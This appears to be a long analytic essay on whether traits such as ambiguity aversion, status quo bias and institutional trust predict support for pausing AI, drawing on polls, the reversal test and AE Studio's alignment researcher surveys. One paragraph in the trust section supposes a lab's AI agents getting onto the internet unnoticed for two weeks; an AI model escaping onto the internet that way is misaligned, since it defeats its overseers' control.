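Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. A small minority of the people Ellsberg questioned preferred the unknown urn, and others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's axioms. Ellsberg also treated the attitude as changeable. In his decision rule, the less a person trusts their best estimate, the more weight they give to the worst case. People who had seen one red ball and one black ball drawn from the unknown urn were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. Better evidence about AI could similarly move someone from favoring a pause to favoring continued development, even if their best estimate of the danger and their temperament stayed the same.

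Attitudes toward ambiguity can also depend on the kind of bet. Later experiments have often found that people avoid ambiguity when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, but seek it when gains are unlikely or losses are likely.

If that pattern holds for AI, a person may have no single α to measure. Someone who sees catastrophe as an unlikely loss would dislike the ambiguity and lean toward a pause, while someone who sees it as a likely loss might prefer to gamble. Someone thinking about an unlikely gain, such as a cure for aging, might like the vague odds. These predictions extrapolate from bets for small sums of money. No published study appears to have measured people's ambiguity aversion and asked the same people about pausing AI.

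### National uncertainty avoidance

The nearest research measures uncertainty avoidance, which is easy to mistake for ambiguity aversion. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on it, defined it as the extent to which members of a culture "feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations". Each country has a single score, so the measure doesn't distinguish between individuals within a country. The scores come from employees' answers about stress at work, breaking company rules and how long they expected to stay with their employer. A person can feel strongly about all of these and still have no preference between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds.

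Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, combined these scores, which ran from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland, with a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. Respondents said whether they were concerned that AI could leave nobody to complain to when something went wrong, make it unclear who was responsible, or cause discrimination. Asked what would best ensure that companies developed AI ethically, 58 percent chose public policy, and 18 percent thought the industry could deal with the matter itself.

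People in countries that scored higher on uncertainty avoidance were more likely to have the concerns about complaints and responsibility. They were no more likely to want government regulation, and somewhat more likely to trust the industry to regulate itself. People who had any of the three concerns were more likely to want government regulation, so Wilczek and colleagues conclude that uncertainty avoidance indirectly increases support for it. This is possible, but the total effect was almost exactly zero. Even with control variables, their models explained only about 2 percent of the variation in each concern.

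The method is also a reason for caution. The researchers adjusted for five types of national media system, each containing just two of the ten countries, so the estimates depend only on comparisons within those pairs. Britain and Ireland have identical scores and contribute nothing, while Poland and the Czech Republic are 19 points apart and supply roughly two thirds of the information. Any other difference between Poles and Czechs could therefore have produced the result. Without any adjustment, people in high-scoring countries were less likely to want government regulation (a correlation of −0.14).

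This study did not measure individuals' traits or preference for a pause. It gives another example of a trait that was associated with more worry about AI but not with more demand for government action.

### Status quo bias and omission bias

Ellsberg expected cautious people to stay with what they were already doing, because the risks of a familiar activity seem known while those of a new one seem ambiguous. He added that this confidence may be "self-deceptive", since people can overlook dangers in what they do every day. Such cautious people will often favor the status quo because they find its results more predictable, whereas people with a status quo bias favor it because it is the status quo.

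Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, separated status quo bias from ambiguity aversion by keeping the options the same and changing only which one was already in place. They gave 486 students a series of decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. In one version, none of the money was invested yet, and students chose among four investments. In others, a large part of it was already in one of the four, and switching cost almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an investment when much of the money was already in it.

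Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if people would otherwise split evenly between two options, making one the status quo would lead 59% to choose it. The effect was weaker when people had a strong preference. A later replication found the bias in three of four scenarios, but not in a choice of car color. If strong preferences also weaken the bias in AI policy, it should affect people who have barely thought about superintelligence much more than people like Coxon and Hubinger.

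People who work on AI have other reasons to continue development. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe how people are reluctant to stop a project after putting money and effort into it, even though they can't recover either. For example, the US Bureau of Reclamation had never halted a dam once construction began, even after finding safety flaws. A lab that has spent billions on data centers could easily behave the same way. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also note that people regret a bad result more when they caused it by doing something new than by doing nothing.

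That asymmetry is related to omission bias, a preference for a harm caused by inaction over a smaller harm caused by action. Suppose a halt to AI development would cause 100 million deaths by delaying new medicines and prevent 400 million expected deaths from AI. A legislator with a strong omission bias might still vote against it, because the vote would cause the 100 million deaths, while the legislator would only have failed to prevent the 400 million. But for an engineer who has to start the next training run, continuing is the action, so the same bias could make the engineer welcome a halt.

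### Today's technology or today's pace

A status quo bias could favor either a pause or continued AI development. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that "status quo" can mean the way things are now or what will happen if nobody intervenes. For most questions these are nearly the same. For example, if you don't touch an inherited portfolio, you will still have it next year. But AI is changing so fast that the two meanings are very different. A pause would preserve today's technology, while continued development would preserve today's pace of progress.

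Two people with equally strong status quo biases may therefore disagree about a pause. One may think of the status quo as a world in which humans are still in charge, and see superintelligence as the radical change and a pause as staying put, while the other may think of it as a world in which a better model comes out every few months, and see an enforced halt as the radical change. As with ambiguity aversion, we can't predict which strategy a person will prefer from the trait unless we also know how they see the choice.

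### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, has to explain why the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts are, so if they can't explain it, we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord were defending the genetic enhancement of intelligence, but they meant the test for any quantity that can go up or down.

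When the test is applied to AI capability, supporters of a pause who think more capable models would make the world worse must say whether it would be better to withdraw the current models and go back to those of 2022. Some would say yes, and they pass. Those who say no have to explain why today's level of capability happens to be the right one. Accelerationists pass easily because they think more capability is better and less is worse.

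The test challenges people who are happy with the current pace of progress, including many supporters of a lab-led plan. Accelerationists pass because they would welcome a crash program to double the pace, and supporters of a pause pass because they think slower is better. But someone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down has to explain why a pace that depends on chip supplies, investors' moods and rivalry between companies happens to be the right one.

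A supporter of a pause can reply to the charge of status quo bias that today's level of AI, even if it isn't ideal, may be the highest level we know people can survive, and that going beyond it might be irreversible. They could add that withdrawing current models would disrupt everyone who relies on them. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs, or a large enough risk, can justify leaving things alone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser likewise count transition costs and uncertainty among the rational reasons for keeping the status quo.

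Someone content with the current pace can also appeal to transition costs. If wolajacy is right that the field would struggle to restart after a pause, the total loss could far exceed the progress missed during the pause. A crash program, on the other hand, might leave no time for safety testing.

Bostrom and Ord object to the reply from risk that uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses, so it supports the status quo only if the expected losses are larger. This is correct for someone who maximizes expected value. But a person who follows the maxmin rule gives no weight to the unexpected gains, so the objection won't move them. What looks like status quo bias in that person may be ambiguity aversion. (Whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable is a separate question.)

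The test is also weaker for very large changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the best level is unlikely to lie within a small step of the present one, but may well lie within a wide range. Going from today's models to superintelligence would be about as large a change as anyone has proposed. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

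Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test, which takes these replies into account. It could be applied to the pace of AI as follows. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the pace of progress. Someone who likes today's pace might support a program that restores it. Years later, the factories reopen while the program is still running, and progress is about to become much faster than it was before the earthquake. If the person wouldn't want the government to slow it down again, they have some reason to want faster progress now.

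The test also works in the other direction. Suppose a discovery doubles the pace of AI research, and the same person supports rules that bring it back down to today's level. The benefits of the discovery eventually run out, and progress will become much slower than it is today if the rules stay. If the person would keep the rules, they have some reason to want a slowdown now. If they would restore today's pace in every one of these cases, they either have a good argument for that pace or are attached to it because they are used to it.

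### Polls that change the default

No published experiment appears to have varied the default option in a question about pausing AI. Polls normally treat development as the default and a pause as the intervention. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults in April that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent said yes and 13 percent said no. Any status quo bias toward continued development was far too weak to produce a majority for it.

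Later that month the pollster divided respondents into three groups to test the wording. Support for a pause was 58 percent when the question gave no context, 61 percent when it mentioned the pause's supporters, and 60 percent when it mentioned both supporters and opponents. That suggests people weren't just deferring to the technology leaders, but continued development was the default in all three versions.

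Two years later, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". About 67 percent were in favor and 16 percent were opposed. The question said when the pause would end, which may have made a pause seem less uncertain to respondents. However, the two polls also differ in date, sample and the kind of AI they describe, so comparing them can't show what effect the wording had.

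An inexpensive experiment could test the effect of the default. Half the participants would read that companies may train larger models unless Congress votes for a halt, and the other half that a halt is already in force and continues unless Congress votes to lift it. If opinion is evenly divided and Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate applies, 41 percent would favor the halt in the first version and 59 percent in the second. About 120 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. A third version, in which the halt is in force but expires unless Congress renews it, would help separate status quo bias from omission bias, because keeping the halt would preserve the status quo but require action.

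People might favor a halt that is already in force because it has held so far and therefore seems less uncertain. To test this, researchers could tell some participants the exact chance that the halt would break and the exact chance that continued development would end in catastrophe, keeping both figures the same whichever option was the default. If the default still affected those participants' choices, ambiguity aversion couldn't be the explanation.

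## Trust in governments and in companies

A pause will hold only if governments can enforce it and companies comply, and a lab-led plan is safe only if the labs are as careful as they promise. People's trust in governments and companies should therefore affect which plan they favor, though only part of that trust is a lasting trait.

### Three kinds of trust

Someone who doesn't trust OpenAI might be suspicious of everyone, of technology companies, or of OpenAI because of something it did.

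General trustingness is a lasting readiness to rely on other people and organizations, and it is clearly a trait. There is some evidence of it in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. People with more confidence in their national government also had more confidence in technology companies, with a correlation of 0.44. Governments and technology companies have very different records, so part of that link probably comes from the people answering. (It could also come from a habit of picking high numbers.)

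Trust in governments and in technology companies depends on events as well as on worldview and techno-skepticism. In 2019, 58 percent of US voters saw big government as the greater threat to the country and 35 percent chose Big Tech. By June 2026, 47 percent chose government and 52 percent Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

A judgment about one organization's record is an empirical belief. In June 2018, 44 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI, as Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. But Americans trusted Facebook the least of the organizations listed, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it. Three months earlier, newspapers had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data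 on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

Suppose a lab's AI agents get onto the internet and nobody at the lab notices for two weeks, much as Sanders's office said of OpenAI. Before the news, Lena thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the lab is careful, and Omar thinks 50 percent. Both believe that a careful lab has a 10 percent chance of such an incident in a given year, and a careless one 40 percent. After the news, Lena's estimate should fall to 50 percent and Omar's to 20 percent. Their beliefs have changed, but their temperaments have not. The remaining 30-point gap may exist because Lena is more trusting in general, or only because they had read different things about the lab.

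Whether the incident changes Lena's trust in other labs also matters. If she trusts only that lab less, she has revised her judgment of its record, but if she trusts all the labs less, the incident has affected her trust in a kind of institution. It would be odd if it also lowered her trust in people with no connection to AI, such as her dentist.

This affects how we test the strong claim. If someone believes one lab is more careful than its rivals, and a researcher records that belief as "trust" and counts trust as a trait, the researcher will wrongly attribute the belief's predictive power to traits.

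### Which plans trust should favor

If people differed only in whom they trusted, we'd expect them to favor roughly these plans:

| | Trusts the government | Distrusts the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts AI companies** | Labs keep building under government oversight | A lab-led plan, or acceleration |
| **Distrusts AI companies** | State control, or an enforced pause | A pause, or open development |

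State control means a government runs or closely directs the most advanced AI work. Open development means publishing models so that anyone can run and modify them, which leaves neither governments nor companies in charge. Trust only loosely predicts which strategy someone prefers, because other values matter too. Someone might trust officials completely and still oppose a ban because they care about liberty.

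The preferences of people who distrust both governments and companies are the hardest to predict. A pause would keep companies from building superintelligence, but a government would have to enforce it. These people might accept government enforcement if they doubt the government's competence more than its intentions, since forbidding large training runs is simpler than supervising them well. If they mainly fear what officials would do with the power to enforce a pause, open development may seem safer.

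This is a serious gap in the theory, because many people distrust both governments and companies. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Sixty-seven percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly, so at least a quarter must distrust both. The share would be about 40 percent if the two answers were unrelated, and it is probably higher because trust in one usually goes with trust in the other.

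Trust in government should also have a larger effect on support for a pause among people who think AI is dangerous. Suppose a pause is worth its costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least five percentage points. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent who gave the government a 50 percent chance of making a pause work would expect a 10-point reduction and support it. If they gave the government a 10 percent chance, they would expect only a two-point reduction and oppose it. But someone with a p(doom) of 4 percent would oppose a pause even if enforcement were perfect, because it could lower the risk by at most four points. A regression that estimates one effect of trust for everybody averages the effect across these people.

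### Why support for regulation can't test this

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people whether "AI requires regulation" without specifying who would write the rules. Later in the survey, it described self-regulation by technology firms as one option. So someone who trusts the labs could agree while thinking of rules that labs set for themselves. Someone who trusts the government could agree because they expect it to regulate well, and someone who distrusts the labs could agree because they want someone to oversee them.

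Many Americans also want more AI regulation from a government they don't trust to do it effectively. In a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If that sample and Gottfried and colleagues' sample both represent the public, at least 32 percent of Americans think the government has done too little and also doubt that it can regulate AI effectively.

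A better question would describe a decision and ask who should make it. For example, respondents could be told that companies are about to train AI far more capable than today's. They would then choose whether the companies should decide how to do this safely, a government agency should approve or block the training, the government should build the AI itself, everyone should stop for now, or anyone should be free to build and share it. Separate questions would cover how competent and how honest people think companies and the government are, and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

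The December 2025 Fox News poll covered by Balara asked voters who should oversee AI. Twenty-eight percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About six in ten wanted some part of government in charge, but they disagreed about which part. The answers don't show whether voters wanted AI development to continue, because any of these bodies could permit it or halt it.

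### American surveys in 2018 and 2023

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and found that they trusted technology companies more than the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest. Forty-one percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the companies, compared with 26 percent for the government. The most trusted developers were university researchers (50 percent) and the US military (49 percent).

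Only 31 percent supported developing AI that outperforms the typical person at almost every economically relevant task, and 27 percent opposed it, even though the reasoning in the table of plans suggests this should have been a good time for a lab-led plan. These are averages, so they don't show whether the people who trusted companies were the ones who wanted such AI.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* tested the link directly in 2023, asking Americans about slowing AI development and about three bans: on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The trust questions covered governments, AI companies, and AI systems such as chatbots and robots. These are the standardized coefficients, adjusted for demographics, ideology and exposure to AI:

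| Predictor | Slowing, without perceived risk | Slowing, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

The results mostly fit the theory. People who trusted governments more wanted more restriction, and people who trusted companies more wanted less. However, trust in companies made no significant difference to support for bans once the model included perceived risk.

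Perceived risk was still the better predictor. Alone, it explained 36 percent of the variance in support for slowing development and 41 percent for bans. The full model explained 46 percent for both, so the trust measures and control variables together added only about 10 and 5 points. Trust added 20 points for slowing and 14 for bans, but only because the researchers entered it before perceived risk.

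The government coefficients are hard to interpret because two of the three questions behind them were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is a belief about whether a slowdown is feasible. With only the question about trust, the coefficients in the full model fall from 0.16 and 0.12 to 0.08 for both outcomes.

Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less keen on slowing AI. The correlation was −0.28 for the single question about trust, but close to zero (−0.05) for all three questions together. People who trust governments tend to trust companies and AI systems too, and people who trust everyone may see little need for a slowdown. The positive coefficient appears when we compare people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. Among them, we'd expect those who trust governments more to be slightly keener on slowing AI.

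Trust in companies also overlaps with perceived risk. One of the trust questions was about whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, and people who think they can't are likely to see AI as dangerous. That may be why adding perceived risk to the model halves the coefficient of trust in companies on support for slowing development. Alternatively, distrust of companies may cause people to see more risk, in which case the coefficient in the full model leaves out the effect that trust has through perceived risk.

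### Seven countries

The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict the American results. In its main regression, support for regulating AI had no significant link to trust in government, trust in technology firms or left-right ideology. Seeing AI as a risk predicted support better than trust did. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI also supported regulation more than others, by 0.26 points.

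Perceived risk wasn't an especially strong predictor, though. The difference between people over 65 and people under 35 was about as large (0.60 points), as were the differences between high and low education (0.66) and high and low income (0.62). The whole model explains only 15 percent of the variance.

Among the correlations the researchers published, support for regulation correlated most strongly with internationalism (0.23), compared with 0.11 for perceived risk. Internationalism is the view that one's country should work with others to solve global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty. This is a political value rather than a forecast, so the correlation could be evidence that traits shape policy preferences. But people answered the question about internationalism immediately after the one about regulation, on the same scale, so a habit of agreeing with statements may explain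 part of the link.

Trust in companies mattered in one survey and not in the other, most likely because the surveys covered different policies. In 2023 people rated slowdowns and bans, which restrict companies, and trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI. In 2025 they rated regulation, which companies might write themselves, and the correlation with support for it was 0.04. The trust questions also differed. Those in the American survey were about governments and companies as parts of the AI system, while those in the seven-country survey were about confidence in them generally. Someone may have little confidence in their government overall but think it could close a data center.

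The two surveys' results on trust in government conflict less than they appear to. In both, trust in government had an unadjusted correlation close to zero with the policy outcome, at −0.05 for slowing AI (using all three questions) and 0.06 for regulation. The American coefficient became positive after adjustment for variables including trust in AI systems, which the seven-country regression left out. That regression also estimated a single effect for all seven countries, so it would not show differences between, say, China and Germany.

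The seven-country survey also included an experiment on who should write AI regulations. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write them, and whether they were national or international. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if government authorities rather than technology firms would write it.

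| Country | Effect of government instead of company authorship (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| China | +10.5 |
| Germany | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 |
| United States | +2.8 |
| India | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Brazil | −2.6 |
| South Africa | −3.0 (not significant) |

Trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules. People with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference for them, but still leaned slightly toward the government. Perceived risk mainly affected the choice between safety and innovation, and had less effect on who people thought should write the rules.

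The researchers hadn't planned the comparisons by trust, and they made several, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because how dangerous people think AI is affects how cautious they want to be, and whom they trust affects who they want in charge. An enforced pause and a lab-led plan differ in both caution and who is in charge, so a researcher would need to measure both perceived danger and trust to predict which one a person prefers.

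### Democracies trust AI less

Trust in AI also varies between countries, and tends to be lower in more democratic ones. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared average attitudes in 47 countries, using a survey of 48,340 adults from late 2024 and early 2025. Each extra point on a 0-to-10 democracy index was associated with 0.18 points less trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque government decisions may be less bothered by opaque decisions from a machine, and that people in less democratic countries may defer more to authority.

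Other factors seem to explain much of the link. It shrinks to 0.04 points and is no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex, education, income and knowledge of AI. Smaller links remain between democracy scores and both accepting AI and seeing it as trustworthy, including when the scores are from 2017, before the AI boom. But the fullest model has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so its estimates are imprecise. People in authoritarian states may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

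Like the national scores for uncertainty avoidance, these averages can't show how individuals within a country differ. And the survey measured trust in AI systems, so it doesn't show whom people would want to control them.

### Trust and the party in power

In 2025, supporters of the governing party in most of the 25 countries surveyed were more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2025). Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe were also generally more likely than other Europeans to trust the US to do so (Pew Research Center, 2025). In the US, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI, according to IT-Online.

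Measured levels of trust in government on AI depend heavily on the survey. Pew Research Center found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their government on AI, according to The Washington Times, but a survey in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the figure at 31 percent, the lowest of any country it covered, according to dev.ua. In the Pew survey, Greece was lowest, at 22 percent.

Comparisons over time are more informative, because the question stays the same while the government changes. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively:

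| Group | 2024, under President Biden | 2026, under President Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

Within two years, Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful. People's general tendency to trust can't explain such a fast reversal. Many people were presumably judging the administration in office, even though the question was about "the U.S. government".

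Some distrust is more durable and doesn't depend on who is president. Most Democrats lacked confidence in the government under Biden, as did most Republicans under Trump. Not many Americans think a different party would handle AI better, either. In a March 2026 poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 20 percent of voters thought Republicans were better on AI, 19 percent preferred Democrats, and 33 percent called both inadequate.

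The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025 gives a rough test of whether trust in government makes people want regulation. If it does, Democrats should have become less keen on regulating AI after the change, and Republicans keener. Yet in the December 2025 Fox News poll, Democrats still favored a slower pace more than Republicans did. Democrats were also losing confidence in AI companies, which complicates the test because it should have made them want more restriction. But the result suggests that people may think of the current president when asked about confidence in government, and of what governments should do in general when asked about regulation.

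Local politicians also seem to have general views about the role of government that affect whether they want AI regulated. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar benefits and harms from AI, but in 2022, 75 percent of the Democrats and 43 percent of the Republicans wanted the government to regulate it. Such similar expectations can't explain much of that gap, so a lasting disagreement over the role of government is a better explanation.

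It can't explain the later changes in opinion. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, support for regulation had risen to 84 percent among the Democrats and 68 percent among the Republicans. Over the same period, the share of officials who thought AI's overall effects up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

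## Who joins AI safety and accelerationist communities

Alignment researchers and accelerationists chose their communities, so they may differ from the public in temperament as well as opinions. Self-selection occurs when people with certain traits choose to join a group or stay in it. If alignment researchers are unusually anxious, self-selection could be the reason, and their anxiety might help explain why many of them want a pause. But years of thinking about catastrophe could also have made them anxious.

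### Four ways a group becomes alike

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations take their character from the people in them. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe the argument as a cycle: an organization attracts people who resemble its members, selects similar people from among them, and loses those who don't fit. Other researchers add socialization, meaning that people change after they join. Each process would show up in a different comparison:

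| Process | How it could make AI safety more anxious | Who to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Anxious people find the subject gripping and apply | People who apply and people who know the field but don't apply |
| Selection | Program directors pick applicants who share their fears | Accepted and rejected applicants |
| Departure | Cheerful people tire of the gloom and leave | Leavers and stayers, on traits measured before anyone left |
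| Socialization | Members grow more anxious the longer they stay | The same people before and after joining, alongside similar people who never joined |

A one-time survey of current members makes none of these comparisons. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues studied about 13,000 managers in 142 US organizations and found that personality differed between organizations, a result that all four processes would produce.

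Data that follow people over time provide better evidence. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used a German survey that measured workers' Big Five traits every four years from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities entered similar occupations. People whose personalities differed from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and people who stayed in similar occupations became more alike. The study tested attraction and selection together because a change of occupation shows who got a job but not who wanted it.

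The resemblance was slight, though. Rossetti and colleagues added up the differences between two people's answers to 15 personality questions, for a distance of 0 to 90. In the 2005–2009 data, any two workers were 23.4 points apart on average, compared with 22.8 for two in the same occupation. You can therefore infer very little about someone's personality from their occupation. Members of an AI safety group might be more alike because they also share a cause, but showing that would require separate evidence.

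Researchers can separate attraction from selection by studying people who have job offers from the same two organizations. *Do People Make the Place?* found that those who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. A similar study could compare people with offers from both an AI lab and a safety nonprofit.

Socialization matters most for the strong claim. Suppose someone studies AI, comes to expect a catastrophe, and becomes anxious as a result. If a researcher then uses that anxiety to predict support for a pause, a consequence of the person's belief will look like a trait that explains their preference.

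### The AE Studio surveys

The most detailed data on personality in AI safety come from two surveys that AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, ran in early 2024. One covered about 125 alignment researchers, and the other covered about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In its call for participants, *survey for alignment researchers*, it promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for each researcher who filled in the form. Of the 93 resulting donations, 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a training program that had publicly said it needed money. One respondent later wrote that the donation had been a strong motive for taking part, and that they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The incentive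 probably didn't distort the results much, since only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp and about 80 percent had funding for their research. But people who read these forums and volunteer for questionnaires may differ from researchers who don't.

The surveys measured the Big Five personality traits, attitudes to risk and three moral values. "Traditionalism" covers respect for authority and custom, "compassion" covers care and fairness, and "liberty" covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to keep one's wealth.

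| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 84% | 60% |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservatives | 4 people | 2 people |
| Neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion | Above the public | Above the public |
| Agreeableness | Close to the public | Above the public |
| Traditionalism | Low | Low |
| Compassion | High | Higher still |
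| Liberty | Spread out, leaning high | Spread out, leaning low |

Respondents differed most from the public in neuroticism. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk may help draw people to AI safety. That would be an example of attraction, but results from a survey of current members are equally consistent with the other three processes.

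It isn't clear that alignment researchers are more neurotic than comparable people. AE Studio's figures for the public came from the study that validated its personality test, and that study's participants appear to have come only from Brazil. The comparison also didn't match people by age or sex, although most of the alignment researchers were men under 30. A better comparison group would be young programmers or machine learning researchers who don't work on safety, because a trait common among programmers could otherwise be mistaken for a trait of people who fear AI.

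The evidence that these groups avoid risk is weaker still. On a five-point scale of general willingness to take risks, most people in both groups scored near the middle, and fewer than 15 percent scored 4 or above. AE Studio gives no comparable figure for the public, who might also score near the middle, so we can't tell whether alignment researchers are unusually cautious.

The effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on each trait. Women tend to score higher on agreeableness, so the larger share of women among the effective altruists may explain part of the difference in that trait.

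AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether they saw themselves as optimists in general, a question that comes close to measuring dispositional optimism, and found a cluster of very high scores among those who led alignment organizations. Leaders made up only 18 percent of the sample, about 22 people. Optimists may be more willing to found an organization, or leaders may have become more optimistic because their organizations survived.

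The surveys also contain a hint about socialization. Most alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. If they had simply adopted what they took to be the group's opinion, they would have given the same answer for themselves as for their colleagues. Their beliefs about timelines were therefore at least partly independent of pressure to conform, although they might have answered differently under their own names.

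More than 60 percent of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The respondent who had wanted to help AI Safety Camp used AE Studio's public analysis tool to divide the sample by experience. Support was around 55 percent among people who had published an alignment paper and around 75 percent among those who hadn't. Any of the four processes could produce this gap. For example, supporters of a pause may leave before publishing, or researchers may become less keen on a pause as they gain experience. The 2023 debate over a pause may also have attracted newcomers who already favored one.

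### Predicting support for a pause from traits

AE Studio also tested whether traits could predict alignment researchers' opinions, including their support for a pause. This is one of the few tests of the weak claim among people who have thought hard about AI strategy.

AE Studio used a random forest to predict researchers' opinions from their trait scores. A random forest combines many decision trees, each built from a random selection of people and traits. Each tree sorts people with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone's liberty score is above 3, and ends in a guess about their opinion. The most common guess becomes the forest's prediction. AE Studio found that these predictions were significantly better than chance on a range of questions. Liberty was the most important trait for predicting support for a pause.

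This result supports the weak claim, but doing "better than chance" can be easy. If 65 percent of a sample supports a pause, you can be right 65 percent of the time by guessing that everyone does. A random forest can also nearly memorize a sample of 125 people, so its accuracy means little unless the researchers test it on people not used to build it. AE Studio doesn't mention such a test in its description.

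A trait's importance in a random forest measures how much the trait helps the trees sort people, but not in which direction. Liberty would get the same score whether the people who valued it most opposed a pause or supported one. Opposition seems more likely, since a pause restricts what people may build. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum drew that conclusion and suggested that it partly explained why much of the alignment community didn't support PauseAI, a campaign group. Cameron Berg of AE Studio replied that most of the sample did support a pause, but added that liberty "generally mediates" willingness to support one. A random forest can't show mediation either, because it only ranks predictors.

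Some trait also has to rank first, even if all of them predict poorly. When AE Studio used the forest to predict whether researchers saw promise in methods for controlling AI, the most important trait was the researchers' self-control. The two have no obvious connection beyond the word "control", so chance may have decided some of these rankings.

The reader who had brought up PauseAI also objected that the statement combines two policies, a pause and a dramatic slowdown. Berg agreed that it couldn't separate them, but said the aim was to learn whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. That is a fair defense, because a marked slowdown is a pause in the broad sense. The more serious problem is that the statement doesn't specify who would impose the pause. Someone who values liberty might welcome an agreement among labs but oppose a ban with prison terms. AE Studio suggested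 asking researchers about a government-enforced pause in a later survey.

AE Studio didn't compare traits with beliefs as predictors, so the forest doesn't test the strong claim. But respondents also said whether they expected artificial general intelligence within five years, whether they expected superintelligence by then, and whether they thought alignment research was on track. Their anonymized answers are public in the code repository *alignment survey dashboard*, so researchers should be able to make the comparison by predicting support for a pause from traits alone, from beliefs alone and from both together, each time testing the predictions on people left out when fitting the model. They could also check whether people who value liberty more are more or less likely to support a pause, and whether optimists are less likely to support one.

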